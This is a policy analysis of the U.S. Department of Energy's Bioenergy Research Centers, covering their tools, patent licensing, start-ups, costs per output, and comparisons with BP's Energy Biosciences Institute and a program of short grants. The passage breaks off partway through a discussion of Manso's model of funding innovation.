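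Going from the first strain to the pilot tank took nine years, six of them with CABBI's support. The drop from 104.6 to 63.1 grams is unsurprising, partly because the team fed sugar gradually into the small tank but supplied it all at once in the large one. A more serious limitation is that cane juice is sugar dissolved in water, so using it avoids the cell wall altogether. The result is an advance in making chemicals from plants, but it doesn't help solve the problem of recalcitrance. Organic acids were still among CABBI's yeast projects when the Department renewed the center, according to Mancuso's *DOE Renews CABBI Five More Years*.

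### Shared methods, data and automated laboratories

The centers have generally developed tools faster than crops, but the tools depend on data that took longer to collect. For example, Boorla and Maranas at Penn State published CatPred, CBI's enzyme-prediction system, in *Nature Communications* in 2025, eight years after CBI began.

An enzyme's speed usually follows a simple rule:

speed = k<sub>cat</sub> × enzyme × S ÷ (K<sub>m</sub> + S)

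Here S is the concentration of the molecule the enzyme acts on, k<sub>cat</sub> is the most reactions one enzyme molecule can complete in a second, and K<sub>m</sub> is the concentration at which it works at half that rate. CatPred predicts both constants, along with one for how strongly an inhibitor slows the enzyme. If k<sub>cat</sub> is 100 per second and both K<sub>m</sub> and S are 2 millimoles per liter, each enzyme molecule completes 50 reactions a second. If K<sub>m</sub> is really 0.2, it completes 91, so a cell model that used 2 would underestimate the enzyme's rate by almost half and could get the rest of the pathway wrong.

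Boorla and Maranas trained CatPred on roughly 23,000 measurements of k<sub>cat</sub>, 41,000 of K<sub>m</sub> and 12,000 of inhibition, which biochemists had published over decades. They also tested it on enzymes unlike any in the training set, where earlier systems had tended to fail. The published system predicts how fast an enzyme will act on a molecule that the user names, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. This is narrower and easier to check than assigning functions to genes nobody understands, which the fiscal 2027 request says CatPred does.

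JBEI started on shared software earlier, and by 2012 it had released a registry where laboratories can store and exchange designs for pieces of DNA. In 2020 its researchers published the Automated Recommendation Tool, a machine learning program that uses data on the strains an engineer has already built to suggest which to build next. That year Zhang and colleagues, a Danish and American team, combined this kind of machine learning with a conventional model of yeast metabolism. Their best new strain made 74 percent more of the amino acid tryptophan than the best strain in the training data. Tryptophan was a test case, not a fuel, but the method works for any product that an instrument can measure quickly.

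Shared data has become a routine output. CBI's researchers published 129 datasets and 104 papers in the year before its June 2026 meeting. Other scientists can reuse the datasets for purposes the center did not plan, as Boorla and Maranas did with old enzyme measurements.

The newest tool is Proteus, which GLBRC calls its "AI-enabled autonomous lab." Michael Botts, who leads the center's High-throughput BioDesign Facility, showed it to Under Secretary Darío Gil on October 26, 2026, according to the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *UW–Madison research tour showcases BioAutomation Lab* (2026). The center appears not to have published results from it yet. An autonomous laboratory could speed up work on microbes, which double in hours, but it cannot shorten a field study that follows switchgrass into its fifth year.

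## Passing results to companies: inventions, licenses and start-ups

The centers don't manufacture anything, so a company has to take up a result before anyone outside research can use it. Companies have taken up some of the centers' software and laboratory tools within a few years, but the one-step microbes are still in testing almost two decades after work on them began.

### From a discovery to a license

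The route starts with an invention disclosure, a form in which a researcher describes a discovery to the institution's licensing office. Under Berkeley Lab's *Reporting Inventions and Electing Title* (2021), the office has two months to report the invention to the Department, two years after that to decide whether to claim ownership, and another year to file a patent application. If a researcher discloses an invention early in the third year of a five-year award, the award could end before anyone files.

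Publishing shortens the timetable. American law gives an inventor one year to file for a patent after making an invention public, and the Department can require a decision as early as 60 days before that year ends, which leaves about ten months. Managers at the Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI) therefore check planned papers and talks for inventions that nobody has reported.

An invention generally belongs to the inventor's employer. The Department owns its national laboratories but hires contractors to run them, and a contractor can claim the rights to what its staff invent. The University of California runs Berkeley Lab, which leads JBEI, and UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities a similar right to their federally funded inventions. The University of Wisconsin's inventions go to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), which patents and licenses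 them. WARF began about a century ago, when a university dean and the inventor of a way to fortify food with vitamin D recruited alumni to negotiate with companies, according to In Business' *After a century investing in innovation, WARF looks to the future*. The government keeps the right to use any of these inventions for its own purposes.

Inventions from a center with many partners have many owners, which could make licensing very difficult for a company that wants an enzyme from one institution and a yeast from another. JBEI's founders dealt with this early, according to the Department of Energy's *Technology Transition Case Study* (2015). Each partner owned its employees' inventions, but all of them agreed that Berkeley Lab would file the patents, negotiate the licenses and sign for everyone.

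Inventors at JBEI presented their work to its senior managers, who decided whether the center would pay half the cost of a patent. By 2015 JBEI's researchers had disclosed 192 inventions, and Berkeley Lab had filed 99 patent applications.

A company can then take an option or a license. An option lets it explore an invention for a limited time but not sell anything. A license lets it sell, and may be exclusive or cover only one use or region, according to Berkeley Lab's *What it Takes to be a Licensee*. The laboratory has to advertise an invention widely before licensing it, so that it doesn't go by default to people the inventor knows. Licensees must normally manufacture in the United States, meet agreed milestones and report on their progress.

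Under Berkeley Lab's *Licensing Income and Royalty Distribution* (2021), the laboratory first recovers its patent costs from licensing income, then gives 35 percent of the remainder to the inventors, 15 percent to their research division and 50 percent to a central research fund. If a license brought in $300,000 and the patents had cost $100,000, the inventors would share $70,000. JBEI used the same 35 percent for every partner's inventors, whatever their own institutions' rules, so no one on a joint team had reason to resent a colleague for getting a larger share.

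### What the centers count

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy published these totals for all the centers since 2007:

| Output | Total |
|---|---|
| Publications | 5,303 |
| Invention disclosures | 1,030 |
| Patent applications | 916 |
| Licenses and options | 361 |
| Patents | 332 |
| Start-ups | 27 |

The U.S. Department of Energy had counted 29 start-ups by January 2026. In May 2026 it still reported 29, along with over 1,000 inventions and "hundreds" of technologies that companies had licensed or optioned.

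The license figure is probably the most misleading. In 2015 JBEI had 23 license and option agreements but reported 59 licensed items, because it counted every American or foreign patent, patent application and copyright separately. A 2017 press release, reproduced in TeselaGen's *DOE Renews Funding for Joint BioEnergy Institute at Berkeley Lab*, credited JBEI with "85 licenses." Slides from the Joint BioEnergy Institute (2019) give 89 at the end of 2017, and a footnote explains that these were also items. If all the centers count this way, and JBEI's 2015 ratio of items to agreements applies to them, the 361 licenses and options represent about 140 agreements. Some of those are options, which don't allow a company to sell a product.

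The start-up figure is a running total of firms launched. It counts a firm that closed after a year, or one that has never worked on fuel, the same as one with a factory. Berkeley Lab's list of start-ups has the same problem, and it covers the whole laboratory, not only JBEI. It still includes Syrrx, a drug-discovery company that Takeda bought in 2005.

JBEI's managers knew these counts were a stopgap. They wrote in 2015 that once the industry matured, people should judge JBEI by products on the market, jobs, money saved and carbon savings. Eleven years later, the Department's progress report has none of those figures for the program.

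Some of these figures would be easy to collect. Berkeley Lab says its licensees already send it progress reports, then royalty reports once they start selling. They also have to report changes of ownership. Each center could therefore publish how many of its licenses have produced any sales, without naming a company or revealing a price. A funder designing a similar program could require this in the first award, before any center has poor results it would rather not publish.

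The counts also leave out people who take what they learned at the centers to companies. The Department says the centers have trained more than 4,000 students and postdoctoral researchers, and by 2015 about sixty JBEI alumni had taken jobs in industry. A scientist who brings a method to a new employer may well matter more than an unused patent, but no one records the move as a technology transfer.

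### What established companies paid for

JBEI at first tried to sell memberships. Companies could join at three levels, with benefits such as early notice of inventions and a seat on an advisory committee. This attracted interest when JBEI had few inventions to offer, but its managers found that companies mainly wanted to do research with its scientists, so JBEI moved to individual projects. Before the first award, the managers had also talked with a large company that wanted part of the federal money. They decided to wait, and in 2015 they still thought that was the right decision.

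By then JBEI had signed 23 research agreements with companies, worth $4.8 million in total. That is less than 3 percent of what it received from the Department over the same period, at roughly $25 million a year. Companies were willing to pay for specific projects, but their funding was far too small to replace the federal award.

The list of projects is a good guide to what was ready for companies to use. Boeing, General Motors and the Norwegian oil company Statoil each licensed JBEI's techno-economic model of a biofuel factory. Most companies interested in the biology, including Bridgestone and the ethanol producer POET, took options instead. The French oil company Total sent its own scientists to work at JBEI and ran four projects there. One, on making the chemical hexene, failed. Another company, Virdia, finished its project and learned that the method might not be economical, a useful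 result that license counts don't include.

### Two firms that sell tools

TeselaGen grew out of j5, a program written by JBEI biochemist Nathan Hillson. According to Berkeley Lab, Hillson spent two days with a spreadsheet planning how to join ten pieces of DNA, then found that an outside company would have done the whole job for less than he had paid for materials. He wrote j5 to plan the assembly and compare the cost of different methods. For a set of 243 related DNA constructs, Berkeley Lab estimated that j5 would cut the cost from $122,000 to under $30,000 and the time from 11 months to six weeks.

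Scientists at more than 250 institutions were using j5 within about a year of its release. Hillson and two partners founded TeselaGen, which licensed the program from Berkeley Lab to build a commercial version. Academic users could still use j5 for free. The company started with its founders' money and two small-business grants from the National Science Foundation. It became a JBEI partner for the third term and now sells AI agents that help biologists design and plan experiments.

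Ansa Biotechnologies worked on the next step, making the DNA. Co-founder Daniel Lin-Arlow said in SynBioBeta's *Synthesizing the Rules* that his lab mates could design tens of constructs in an afternoon but then had to wait a month to see whether they worked. Manufacturers still used a chemical process that had barely changed in 35 years, and he and Sebastian Palluk wanted to use enzymes instead. The two had worked together as doctoral researchers at JBEI, according to Startup Intros' *Ansa Biotechnologies*, and Berkeley Lab lists the company among its start-ups.

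They founded Ansa in 2018. It raised $54.4 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $131.6 million (Parsers VC's *Ansa Biotechnologies Powers Genetic Innovation with $54.4M Funding* (2025)). That month it began selling pieces of DNA 50,000 letters long, with delivery in 25 days or less (Ansa Biotechnologies 2025). Under the 2016 call, each center could plan on receiving enough free DNA in a year to make ten such pieces. Ansa also licenses TeselaGen's software.

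Neither company makes fuel. Their products could help others develop fuel microbes faster, but drug companies also use them and can pay more.

### Lygos moves away from fuel

Lygos was the first company to come out of JBEI. Its five founders included Jay Keasling, who directs the center, according to R&D World. Lygos's original technology rearranged a family of enzymes that drug companies use to make antibiotics, so that microbes would turn sugar into industrial chemicals. The enzymes could also make biofuels, but the company's president, Clem Fortman, said it would pursue chemicals first because they offered "a faster pathway to revenue" (Krueger, 2012, *JBEI spins out Lygos to commercialize sugar-metabolizing microbes*).

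Lygos's first main product was malonic acid, an ingredient in drugs and other chemicals. Manufacturers usually make malonic acid from oil, using cyanide. Berkeley Lab (2017) reported that Lygos went from discovery to pilot scale in less than four years, at a cost competitive with the usual process. The company ran the pilot in a public test facility at Berkeley Lab, so it did not have to build its own. By July 2016 it had 15 employees and had received federal support, including a 2013 award under a program for advanced biofuels (Dietrich, 2016, in *Engineering yeast to convert sugar into high-value chemicals*). Around the end of that year it raised $13 million from investors.

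The company then changed products again, working on cannabinoids and on aspartic acid, which goes into biodegradable polymers. In April 2022 it agreed to merge with Flexible Solutions International, a maker of such polymers, and issued $160 million in convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, according to Green Chemicals Blog. Biofuels Digest's *FSI and Lygos cancel merger* (2022) reported that the companies cancelled the merger that October without giving a reason. It isn't clear how much of the $160 million Lygos kept.

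Lygos has since agreed to hand over its pilot plant in Hayward, California, to BioMADE, a manufacturing institute with Defense Department funding, which will open the plant to other companies. Lygos will remain a customer and concentrate on selling its polymers (Manufacturing USA's *BioMADE and Lygos to Fast-Track Pilot Biomanufacturing Facility in California*). Lygos has also announced plans for a large biorefinery in Iowa with the company CJ Bio, according to *Chemical Engineering*.

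Lygos has lasted about sixteen years and raised a good deal of money, and by the centers' count it is a success. But it has effectively left bioenergy. Fortman planned in 2012 to earn money from chemicals and leave fuels for later, and Lygos does not appear to have returned to fuels.

### Sugars, yeasts and crops

The Great Lakes center's first firms stayed closer to the program's original problem. In October 2012 WARF licensed a process from the laboratory of Ron Raines, a Wisconsin biochemist, to Hyrax Energy, which Raines had helped found. The license was the center's first, and Hyrax was its first start-up, according to the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *2012 Science Report* (2012). The process used ionic liquids to break down plant material without enzymes. Jim Dumesic, a chemical engineer at Wisconsin, founded GlucanBio to scale up technology from his work at the center.

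Xylome, a company in Madison, licensed yeasts that ferment glucose together with xylose, a five-carbon sugar. The agreement covered ethanol and other products, and the company expected to run commercial trials (Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *Technology package covers unconventional strains for the production of biofuel, renewable chemicals*). UW–Madison lists Xylome among its energy spin-offs operating in Wisconsin.

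The public record on these three is mostly announcements from their early years, before they had anything to sell. None appears to have built a commercial facility that makes fuel from plant cell walls, but all three still count toward the 29.

Afingen, another JBEI firm, develops ways to fine-tune the genes of crops. In 2015 it held options on JBEI inventions and had two research projects under way with the center, funded by federal small-business grants. Its employees worked beside the center's scientists. At the time, JBEI's managers expected companies to adopt the center's plant technologies between 2025 and 2030, so it is early to call Afingen's slow progress a failure.

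The record of CABBI, the newest center, is harder to assess. Yong-Su Jin, a CABBI researcher, co-founded SugarLogix, which uses yeast to make the sugars that infant formula lacks, according to IGB, the genomics institute at the University of Illinois. His role in both doesn't show that CABBI funded the invention, so the firm should be left out of the count unless there is evidence that it did.

### Terragia still wants to make fuel

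Terragia Biofuel grew out of the program's longest line of work. Lee Lynd, an engineer at Dartmouth College, worked for years with Oak Ridge's two successive centers on *Clostridium thermocellum*, a bacterium that breaks down plant material and ferments it in one step. He and his co-founders started the company in 2022, fifteen years after the first Oak Ridge center opened, and licensed several technologies from the current one, the Center for Bioenergy Innovation. Terragia raised $6 million in March 2024 from investors led by Engine Ventures and Energy Impact Partners, according to the center's *Terragia secures $6M to develop cost-competitive, low-carbon biofuel technology* (2024).

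Terragia plans to avoid both big processing costs. Its bacteria need no added enzymes, and it would grind the plant material during fermentation instead of pretreating it with chemicals. It wants to sell the process to existing ethanol producers, who could add it to their factories and make ethanol from corn stalks and leaves they now treat as waste.

Terragia's product is ethanol, which the Department ruled out as a target fuel in 2016. The company plans to avoid the crowded gasoline market by supplying fuel for aircraft. A further chemical step would turn ethanol that still contains 20 percent water into a component of jet fuel, which saves the cost of removing that water (Center for Bioenergy Innovation). But a factory still has to get from a dilute broth to 80 percent ethanol. In 2016 the bacterium's best broth contained much less ethanol than distillers want, so whether the process is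 profitable probably still depends on the broth's concentration.

In January 2026 the start-up Terragia was still evaluating its technology. It was working with Idaho National Laboratory's partners on preparing corn stover (*Optimizing corn stover processing*, 2026). Dirty bales of corn stover had caused problems at the POET-DSM factory in Iowa. Terragia remains a partner in the Oak Ridge center, and federal money still supports work on its technology.

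### Which results sold

The table sorts the firms by whether their business depends on getting cheap sugar out of plant cell walls, the problem the centers were set up to solve.

| Firm | Product | Needs to break down plant walls? | Known private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeselaGen | Software for designing DNA | No | Founders' own, at the start |
| Ansa | Made-to-order DNA | No | $131.6 million in total |
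| Afingen | Crop traits | No | Not public |
| Lygos | Chemicals, now polymers | No | $13 million, then $160 million in notes |
| Hyrax | Sugar from plant material | Yes | Not public |
| GlucanBio | Chemicals from plant material | Yes | Not public |
| Xylome | Yeasts for several kinds of sugar | Partly | Not public |
| Terragia | Ethanol for jet fuel | Yes | $6 million |

Only Terragia is clearly aiming at fuel today. Ansa has raised about 22 times as much.

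Investors have good reasons to prefer companies that sell design software to companies that make fuel. A laboratory that buys the software saves money on its next experiment, and the seller needs no factory. A fuel company has to build a plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars, keep it running on dirty straw and still match the price of oil. Investors had watched several ethanol plants fail to do this.

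JBEI's managers were more hopeful, arguing in 2015 that chemicals could lead to fuels because companies tend to cut their costs as they gain experience with fermentation. That may be true of fermentation, but it does little to make plant cell walls cheaper to break down, since a chemical company can buy sugar made from corn. Lygos used the price of corn in its 2016 cost estimates, and a firm that plans to use corn has no reason to learn how to break down switchgrass.

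These eight firms have also probably done better on average than the twenty or so other start-ups in the count, because companies are more likely to issue a press release when they raise money than when they fold. The Department could settle the question by publishing a one-page list of each firm, its product and whether it is still in business.

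## Judging what the money bought: costs, results and fair comparisons

To judge whether the centers were a good use of the money, an evaluator would need to know what would have happened if the Department had spent it another way. Even a full list of the start-ups would not show that, and nobody can observe it, because the Department never gave a comparable group of researchers the same money in three-year grants. An evaluator can still add up the cost, examine what each result required, and compare two programs that worked on the same problem under different terms.

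### The cost since 2007

Auditors did the sum for the first ten years. In the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Science's Bioenergy Research Centers* (2015), they put the Department's commitment at nearly $793.5 million, which breaks down as follows:

- 3 centers × $25 million × 10 years = $750 million
- 3 centers × $10 million in start-up money = $30 million
- Extra money from the 2009 economic stimulus law = $13.5 million

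Only planned amounts are available for fiscal 2018 to 2025. Five years at $89 million, one at $110 million and two at up to $120 million come to $795 million. That brings the total through fiscal 2025 to about $1.59 billion, or roughly $1.9 billion in 2023 dollars, excluding the free DNA sequencing and whatever the host institutions spent on buildings.

The two periods happened to cost almost the same, so their outputs can be compared side by side. The table uses the Department of Energy's counts for the first decade. For the second period, it subtracts those counts from the July 2025 totals in the DOE Bioenergy Research Centers' *Delivering Advanced Biofuels & Bioproducts to the Marketplace* (2025).

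| Output | Count, first 10 years | Cost of each | Count, next 8 years | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,696 | $294,000 | 2,607 | $305,000 |
| Invention disclosures | 619 | $1.3 million | 411 | $1.9 million |
| Patents | 101 | $7.9 million | 231 | $3.4 million |
| Start-ups | 14 | $56.7 million | 13 | $61.2 million |

Each unit cost is the total cost for the period divided by the number of results, so $793.5 million ÷ 14 start-ups = $56.7 million per start-up. The Department gives only one total for trainees, nearly 4,000 by July 2025, and $1,588.5 million ÷ 4,000 is about $397,000 per trainee.

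### Why each ratio misleads

The cost per paper barely changed before adjusting for inflation, and fell by about a sixth after. But other funders often paid for part of the work. Several shared the cost of the 2013 estimate of fuel from marginal land, for example, and each could count the whole paper as its own. A brief technical note also counts as much as a field study that took seventeen years.

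Patents come years after the research behind them, so the first decade's money probably paid for many of the 231 that came later. The fall in disclosures is harder to interpret, because researchers may have had fewer new ideas or may have moved toward field data and models, which generally aren't patented.

Start-ups also lag the research. The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers (2020) counted 20 by April of that year, six more than the earlier count. If the first decade's research led to all six, the cost per start-up for that decade falls from $56.7 million to $39.7 million. With so few start-ups, a few founders' decisions about when to incorporate can change that cost by nearly a third.

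The trainee count combines undergraduates who may have stayed for a summer with postdoctoral researchers who stayed for years. Most of them would have trained elsewhere if the centers had not existed, so the program's contribution is what they learned there beyond what an ordinary laboratory would have taught them, and nobody has measured that.

Each of these ratios divides the total cost by a single kind of output, so a center that solved recalcitrance and gave the solution away would have a very high cost per start-up.

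The DOE Office of Inspector General's 2015 audit checked whether the Department managed the centers properly, so it is no help in judging what the money bought. The auditors sampled 300 transactions worth nearly $21 million and questioned $303,796 in animal-care committee costs charged to Oak Ridge's center, along with $2,275 in travel. The Department also recovered $405 that the Great Lakes center had spent on alcoholic drinks. The centers reported meeting their own goals on time, and outsiders reviewed each one every year. But the auditors found that the Office of Science had set no performance measures for the centers, which left officials without an agreed standard for judging the research eight years into the program.

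### Which results needed a long award

It is more useful to ask of each result whether a series of short awards could have produced it. A result needed continuity if a lapse in funding after three years would probably have prevented it. It needed scale if the work required more people, equipment or kinds of expertise at once than a grant of about $1 million can buy.

| Result | What it needed | Could short awards have produced it? |
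|---|---|---|
| Falling yields in aging switchgrass and miscanthus | Continuity | Very unlikely |
| Soil carbon measured under perennial crops | Continuity | Very unlikely |
| Ethanol from *Clostridium thermocellum* | Continuity | Probably not |
| Switchgrass with less GAUT4 activity | Continuity and scale | Probably not |
| Screening of 1,100 wild cottonwoods | Scale | Only a smaller version |
| *E. coli* that digests switchgrass and makes fuels | Scale | Perhaps, through a collaboration |
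| Succinic acid from yeast | Some continuity | Perhaps, with three grants in a row |
| Zip-lignin poplar | Some continuity | Perhaps, with two grants in a row |
| Break-even model for chemicals grown in crops | Neither | Yes |
| j5, the DNA design software | Neither | Yes |
| CatPred, the enzyme predictor | Neither | Yes |

These are judgments, and a plant chemist might move two or three rows. The placements at the top and bottom of the table are the firmest, because a missed harvest leaves a permanent gap in a yield record, while two researchers built CatPred mostly from measurements others had already published.

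The field plots also show how easily funding from a series of short awards can be interrupted. Seventeen years passed between planting and the paper on falling yields. Covering that time with three-year grants would have taken five successful renewals. If a team had a 70 percent chance of winning each renewal, a figure chosen only for illustration, its chance of winning all five would be 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 17 percent. With five-year awards it would have needed three renewals, and its chance would be 34 percent. In practice the Great Lakes center has won every renewal, so its plots were much safer than either figure suggests.

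But a center isn't the only way to keep a field experiment going, as the National Science Foundation's long support for the older Kellogg plots shows. That example has some survivorship bias, since an experiment that lost its funding in year four would have left no long record.

In the microbial work, the team was the fragile part. *C. thermocellum* was so hard to engineer at first that a three-year grant begun in 2007 would have produced some new laboratory methods and hardly any fuel, and a reviewer might well have declined to renew it. The BioEnergy Science Center's leaders described their core strength as managing and integrating expertise from many institutions. The GAUT4 work supports this self-assessment, because it needed pectin specialists, people who could modify switchgrass, a three-year field trial and laboratories that could measure sugar and ethanol.

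Scale helped most in searches. The U.S. Department of Energy (2016) listed hundreds of newly identified plant genes among the centers' main achievements. A small team could have found some of them, but it would have had to choose candidates in advance, and most researchers would not have chosen a pectin gene.

Most of the results that needed continuity did not need much scale. A field plot needs land, a few staff and a harvester for a very long time, but it costs a small fraction of $25 million a year. A funder could pay for a few long experiments and some large short ones, such as screens that need a lot of equipment briefly, without building a center. The argument for a center depends on work like GAUT4 that needs both continuity and scale, and on the hope that a large organization will protect its small long-lived projects when money is tight. The Great Lakes center has a mixed record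 on that, since it kept its Michigan plots but retired the Wisconsin ones.

### BP's ten-year institute

In February 2007, four months before the Department announced its centers, BP promised $500 million for an Energy Biosciences Institute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil giant primes the biofuel pump with $500 million*. The University of California, Berkeley led the institute, with the University of Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as partners. Its main aim, like that of the centers, was to make fuel from plants, and Berkeley Lab was part of both programs.

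The contract, signed that November, ran for ten years. *The Energy Biosciences Institute*, a presentation by the institute's director, Somerville, reports that about $350 million was for open academic research. The rest was presumably for BP's own scientists, who worked on site. At $35 million a year, the academic side was larger than any one federal center. BP also got favorable patent terms, which the Department had not asked for. *Berkeley's Pact With BP for Research Institute Gives Company Favorable Terms* (Blumenstyk, 2007) reported that some of these terms favored the company in ways that seemed unusual for a university agreement.

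On paper this was a much stronger commitment than the Department's five-year awards. But the contract let BP reduce its funding, and it did after oil prices collapsed. According to a California Magazine article quoted in IPBiz's *BP pulls plug on funding UC/Berkeley biofuel work* (2015), BP cut nearly a third of the 2015 money and more from the following two years, with almost $100 million of the $350 million still unspent. About 150 researchers, students and support staff were expected to lose their jobs. Investigate Midwest put the withdrawal at $75 million and reported that the institute employed more than 560 people and that BP was also looking to sell parts of its cellulosic biofuel business.

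The federal centers kept their planned budgets through the same fall in oil prices. Neither funder was legally bound to pay in full. Cheap oil made the research less valuable to BP and also left the company with less cash, whereas the Department's money depended on Congress, where cheap oil was one consideration among many. One company and one contract can't establish that public funders are steadier in general, but the case does show that a ten-year term offers little protection if the funder can leave and has a reason to.

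The institute still left a long run of field data, which a short grant would not have. BP's money was to pay for research on about 340 acres at Illinois (University of Illinois News Bureau, *Initiative will put Illinois at forefront of farm bioenergy production*). Researchers there compared miscanthus, switchgrass and native grasses at what became the Energy Farm (Sen, *15 Years of IGB*). When CABBI opened in 2017, it took over plots that BP's money had helped to establish and gained nearly a decade of data it had not paid for. If Illinois had lost that year's competition, the data collection might have stopped.

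### Thirteen rounds of short grants

The closest thing to a control group for the centers is Plant Feedstock Genomics for Bioenergy, a joint program of three-year grants that the Energy and Agriculture Departments started a year before the centers. The U.S. Department of Energy and USDA's *Plant Feedstock Genomics for Bioenergy Joint Awards 2006–2018* (2019) lists 106 projects costing $110.2 million, a little over $1 million each. Funding rose from $5.7 million in 2006 to a peak of $12.6 million in 2014, then fell to $6.4 million by 2018. The 2013 round was typical, with seven awards ranging from about $860,000 to $1.5 million, according to Nursery Management, a trade magazine.

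Thirteen rounds together cost less than five years of one center.

Some teams did build long projects out of short grants. Luca Comai at the University of California, Davis won awards in 2011, 2014 and 2017. His team used the first to create poplar hybrids with unusual combinations of chromosome segments, the second to extend the collection and study how the number of copies of a gene affects growth, and the third to look for disease resistance in the same trees. Erik Sacks at Illinois won three awards for work on miscanthus and its relatives, and Larry Smart at Cornell won two for willow. Work on a subject could also continue across different teams. Between 2014 and 2018, four grants at three universities supported the domestication of pennycress, a winter weed with oily seeds.

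The 106 grants went to 84 lead investigators, of whom only 18 won more than one and only four won three. Some of the other 66 may have continued with money from elsewhere, and some had probably finished their projects. Even so, a researcher who started a ten-year project on one of these grants could not reasonably have counted on the program to fund all of it.

The program's first call for proposals excluded field testing, yet one of the first nine awards, to Clint Chapple at Purdue, included measurements of modified poplars in field plots. A 2016 project on camelina, an oilseed, included repeated trials in two states. Short grants can pay for field work, but they end before a perennial crop reaches old age.

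The agencies' list gives each project's goals but not its results, so a fair cost per paper can't be calculated for this program. Some of the products were tools that other scientists could use. For example, John Vogel's group at the Agriculture Department used three awards to build a public collection of mutants of *Brachypodium*, a small grass that stands in for larger crops in experiments.

| Program | Money | Terms | What happened |
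|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy Research Centers, first decade | $793.5 million | Five years, renewed once | Kept their planned funding; missed the ethanol price goal |
| Energy Biosciences Institute | $500 million pledged | Ten years, with a right to cut | BP withdrew about $75 million; CABBI took over the Illinois plots |
| Genomics grants, 2006 to 2018 | $110.2 million | Up to three years | 18 of 84 lead investigators won again |

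The groups also overlapped, which weakens any comparison among them. John Ralph, whose work led to zip-lignin, had a 2006 genomics grant to develop faster ways of analyzing cell walls. Chris Somerville had one the same year and went on to direct BP's institute. Jerry Tuskan, who now leads the Center for Bioenergy Innovation, had one in 2007. If these short grants helped the scientists prepare for larger programs, the grants deserve part of the credit for the centers' results. The centers could also have improved the grants' results, since a grantee working near a center has equipment and colleagues that the grant did not pay for.

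The small program could not simply have been scaled up either. At its average cost per grant, $793.5 million would have paid for about 760 projects over ten years, or 76 a year, but the agencies were choosing around nine. The 50th-best proposal in a round would probably have been much weaker than the fifth.

### The case against the centers

A taxpayer could reasonably complain that, after $1.59 billion, there is still no cheap fuel from plant cell walls. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Department still wanted the centers to resolve the "remaining fundamental research challenges" of making products from plants.

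Defenders answer, correctly, that the centers were responsible only for the basic science, not for building factories. The separate Department office responsible for factories also fell short. It spent about $603 million over more than seven years on pilot, demonstration and commercial biorefineries without meeting its goals, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Department of Energy's Financial Assistance* (2013). But Biofuels Digest's *Inspector-General says DOE behind on integrated Biorefinery goals* summed up the audit by saying the projects were not ready, and one reason may have been that the underlying science wasn't ready either, which would weaken the centers' defense.

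Supporters in Congress have gone further. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, warned in a 2022 speech (*Opening Statement of Ranking Member Randy Weber*) that without this research the country could be stuck with conventional biofuels that "may never be cost-effective." No evidence could prove that wrong, because a lack of progress can be used to argue for more research.

The centers' failure to produce cheap cellulosic fuel is good evidence that the program fell short of its first goal, but poor evidence about whether long awards were a mistake. An oil company with a ten-year contract, an office that paid for factories, and a program of three-year grants all worked on the same problem, and none of them succeeded either. Since four quite different arrangements failed, the most likely explanation is that cellulosic fuel was very hard to make at a price competitive with oil.

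A second objection is that the Department has kept paying the same institutions. Congress once required the Energy Secretary to set up at least seven centers by competition, with at least one in each of the regions the government uses to track petroleum supplies. The Department never had more than four, and Congress removed the requirement in 2022, according to the editorial notes in the U.S. Code. The third term's budget would have covered seven centers with about half the staff each. That would have tested more ideas but given up the scale that supposedly justifies having centers.

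The seventeen-year field record is a stronger argument for continuing to fund the plots than for continuing to fund a whole institution, though defenders can point out that steady support for the same teams made the record possible. The Department could protect a field experiment or a seed collection while letting a new team take over the center that runs it. CABBI's inheritance of the BP plots suggests that such a handover is feasible.

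The strongest objection, at least on the numbers, is that the centers take money that could go to small teams. In fiscal 2023 the centers received $110 million, a third of the $328.7 million for Genomic Science, the budget line that also funds individual grants. That was about as much as the genomics program had awarded in all thirteen of its rounds combined. When money is tighter, officials tend to protect the centers. In its fiscal 2025 budget request, the Department proposed $12.3 million less for Genomic Science than in 2023 and planned to scale back microbial research on biofuels, while the centers would take on new research.

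The reply is that small teams kept most of the budget line, though it also has to cover databases and other large projects. They can also still compete for money to study energy crops. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Systems Biology Research to Advance Bioenergy Crop Production* (2024) announced $75 million for this, more than the genomics program gave out in its first six rounds. The Department has never tried to find out whether small teams would have used another $50 million a year better than the centers did.

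The Department of Energy has the records to start a fair comparison, because reviewers evaluated every team in the first competition. It could follow the scientists in the proposals that narrowly lost, record what other funding they won, and compare their next ten years of work with that of the narrow winners. The comparison would be rough, because there were only about ten losing teams and some of their members probably joined a center later. But it would be closer to a control group than anything now available, and the coming re-competition will create a new set of losing teams to follow from the start.

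## What studies of long and short research awards have found

Nobody has yet followed the teams that lost the bioenergy competitions, but economists have compared scientists on different kinds of grants elsewhere, mostly in American medical research. People often speak of "long-term funding" as if it were one thing, but it combines at least four:

- Length is the number of years an award covers.
- Size is how much money it provides.
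- Certainty of renewal is how safely a team can count on more money when the award ends, without a gap.
- Freedom to change direction is how easily researchers can drop one line of work for another without applying again.

A funder can change any of these without changing the others. BP's ten-year contract, for example, proved less secure than the bioenergy centers' five-year awards.

### Why a funder might pay for failure

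In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modeled how to pay someone to try a method that will probably fail. In each of two periods, a scientist can use a proven method, try a new one or shirk, and the work then succeeds or fails. The funder sees the result but not the scientist's choice.

Manso's base case uses these chances of success:

| Choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Shirking | 25 percent |
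| Proven method | 50 percent |
| New method, first try | 30 percent |
| New method, after one success with it | 70 percent |
| New method, after one failure with it | 13 percent |

A sensible scientist who tries the new method keeps it after a success and returns to the proven one after a failure. The expected number of successes over two periods is then:

proven method throughout = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00

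new method first = 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.86

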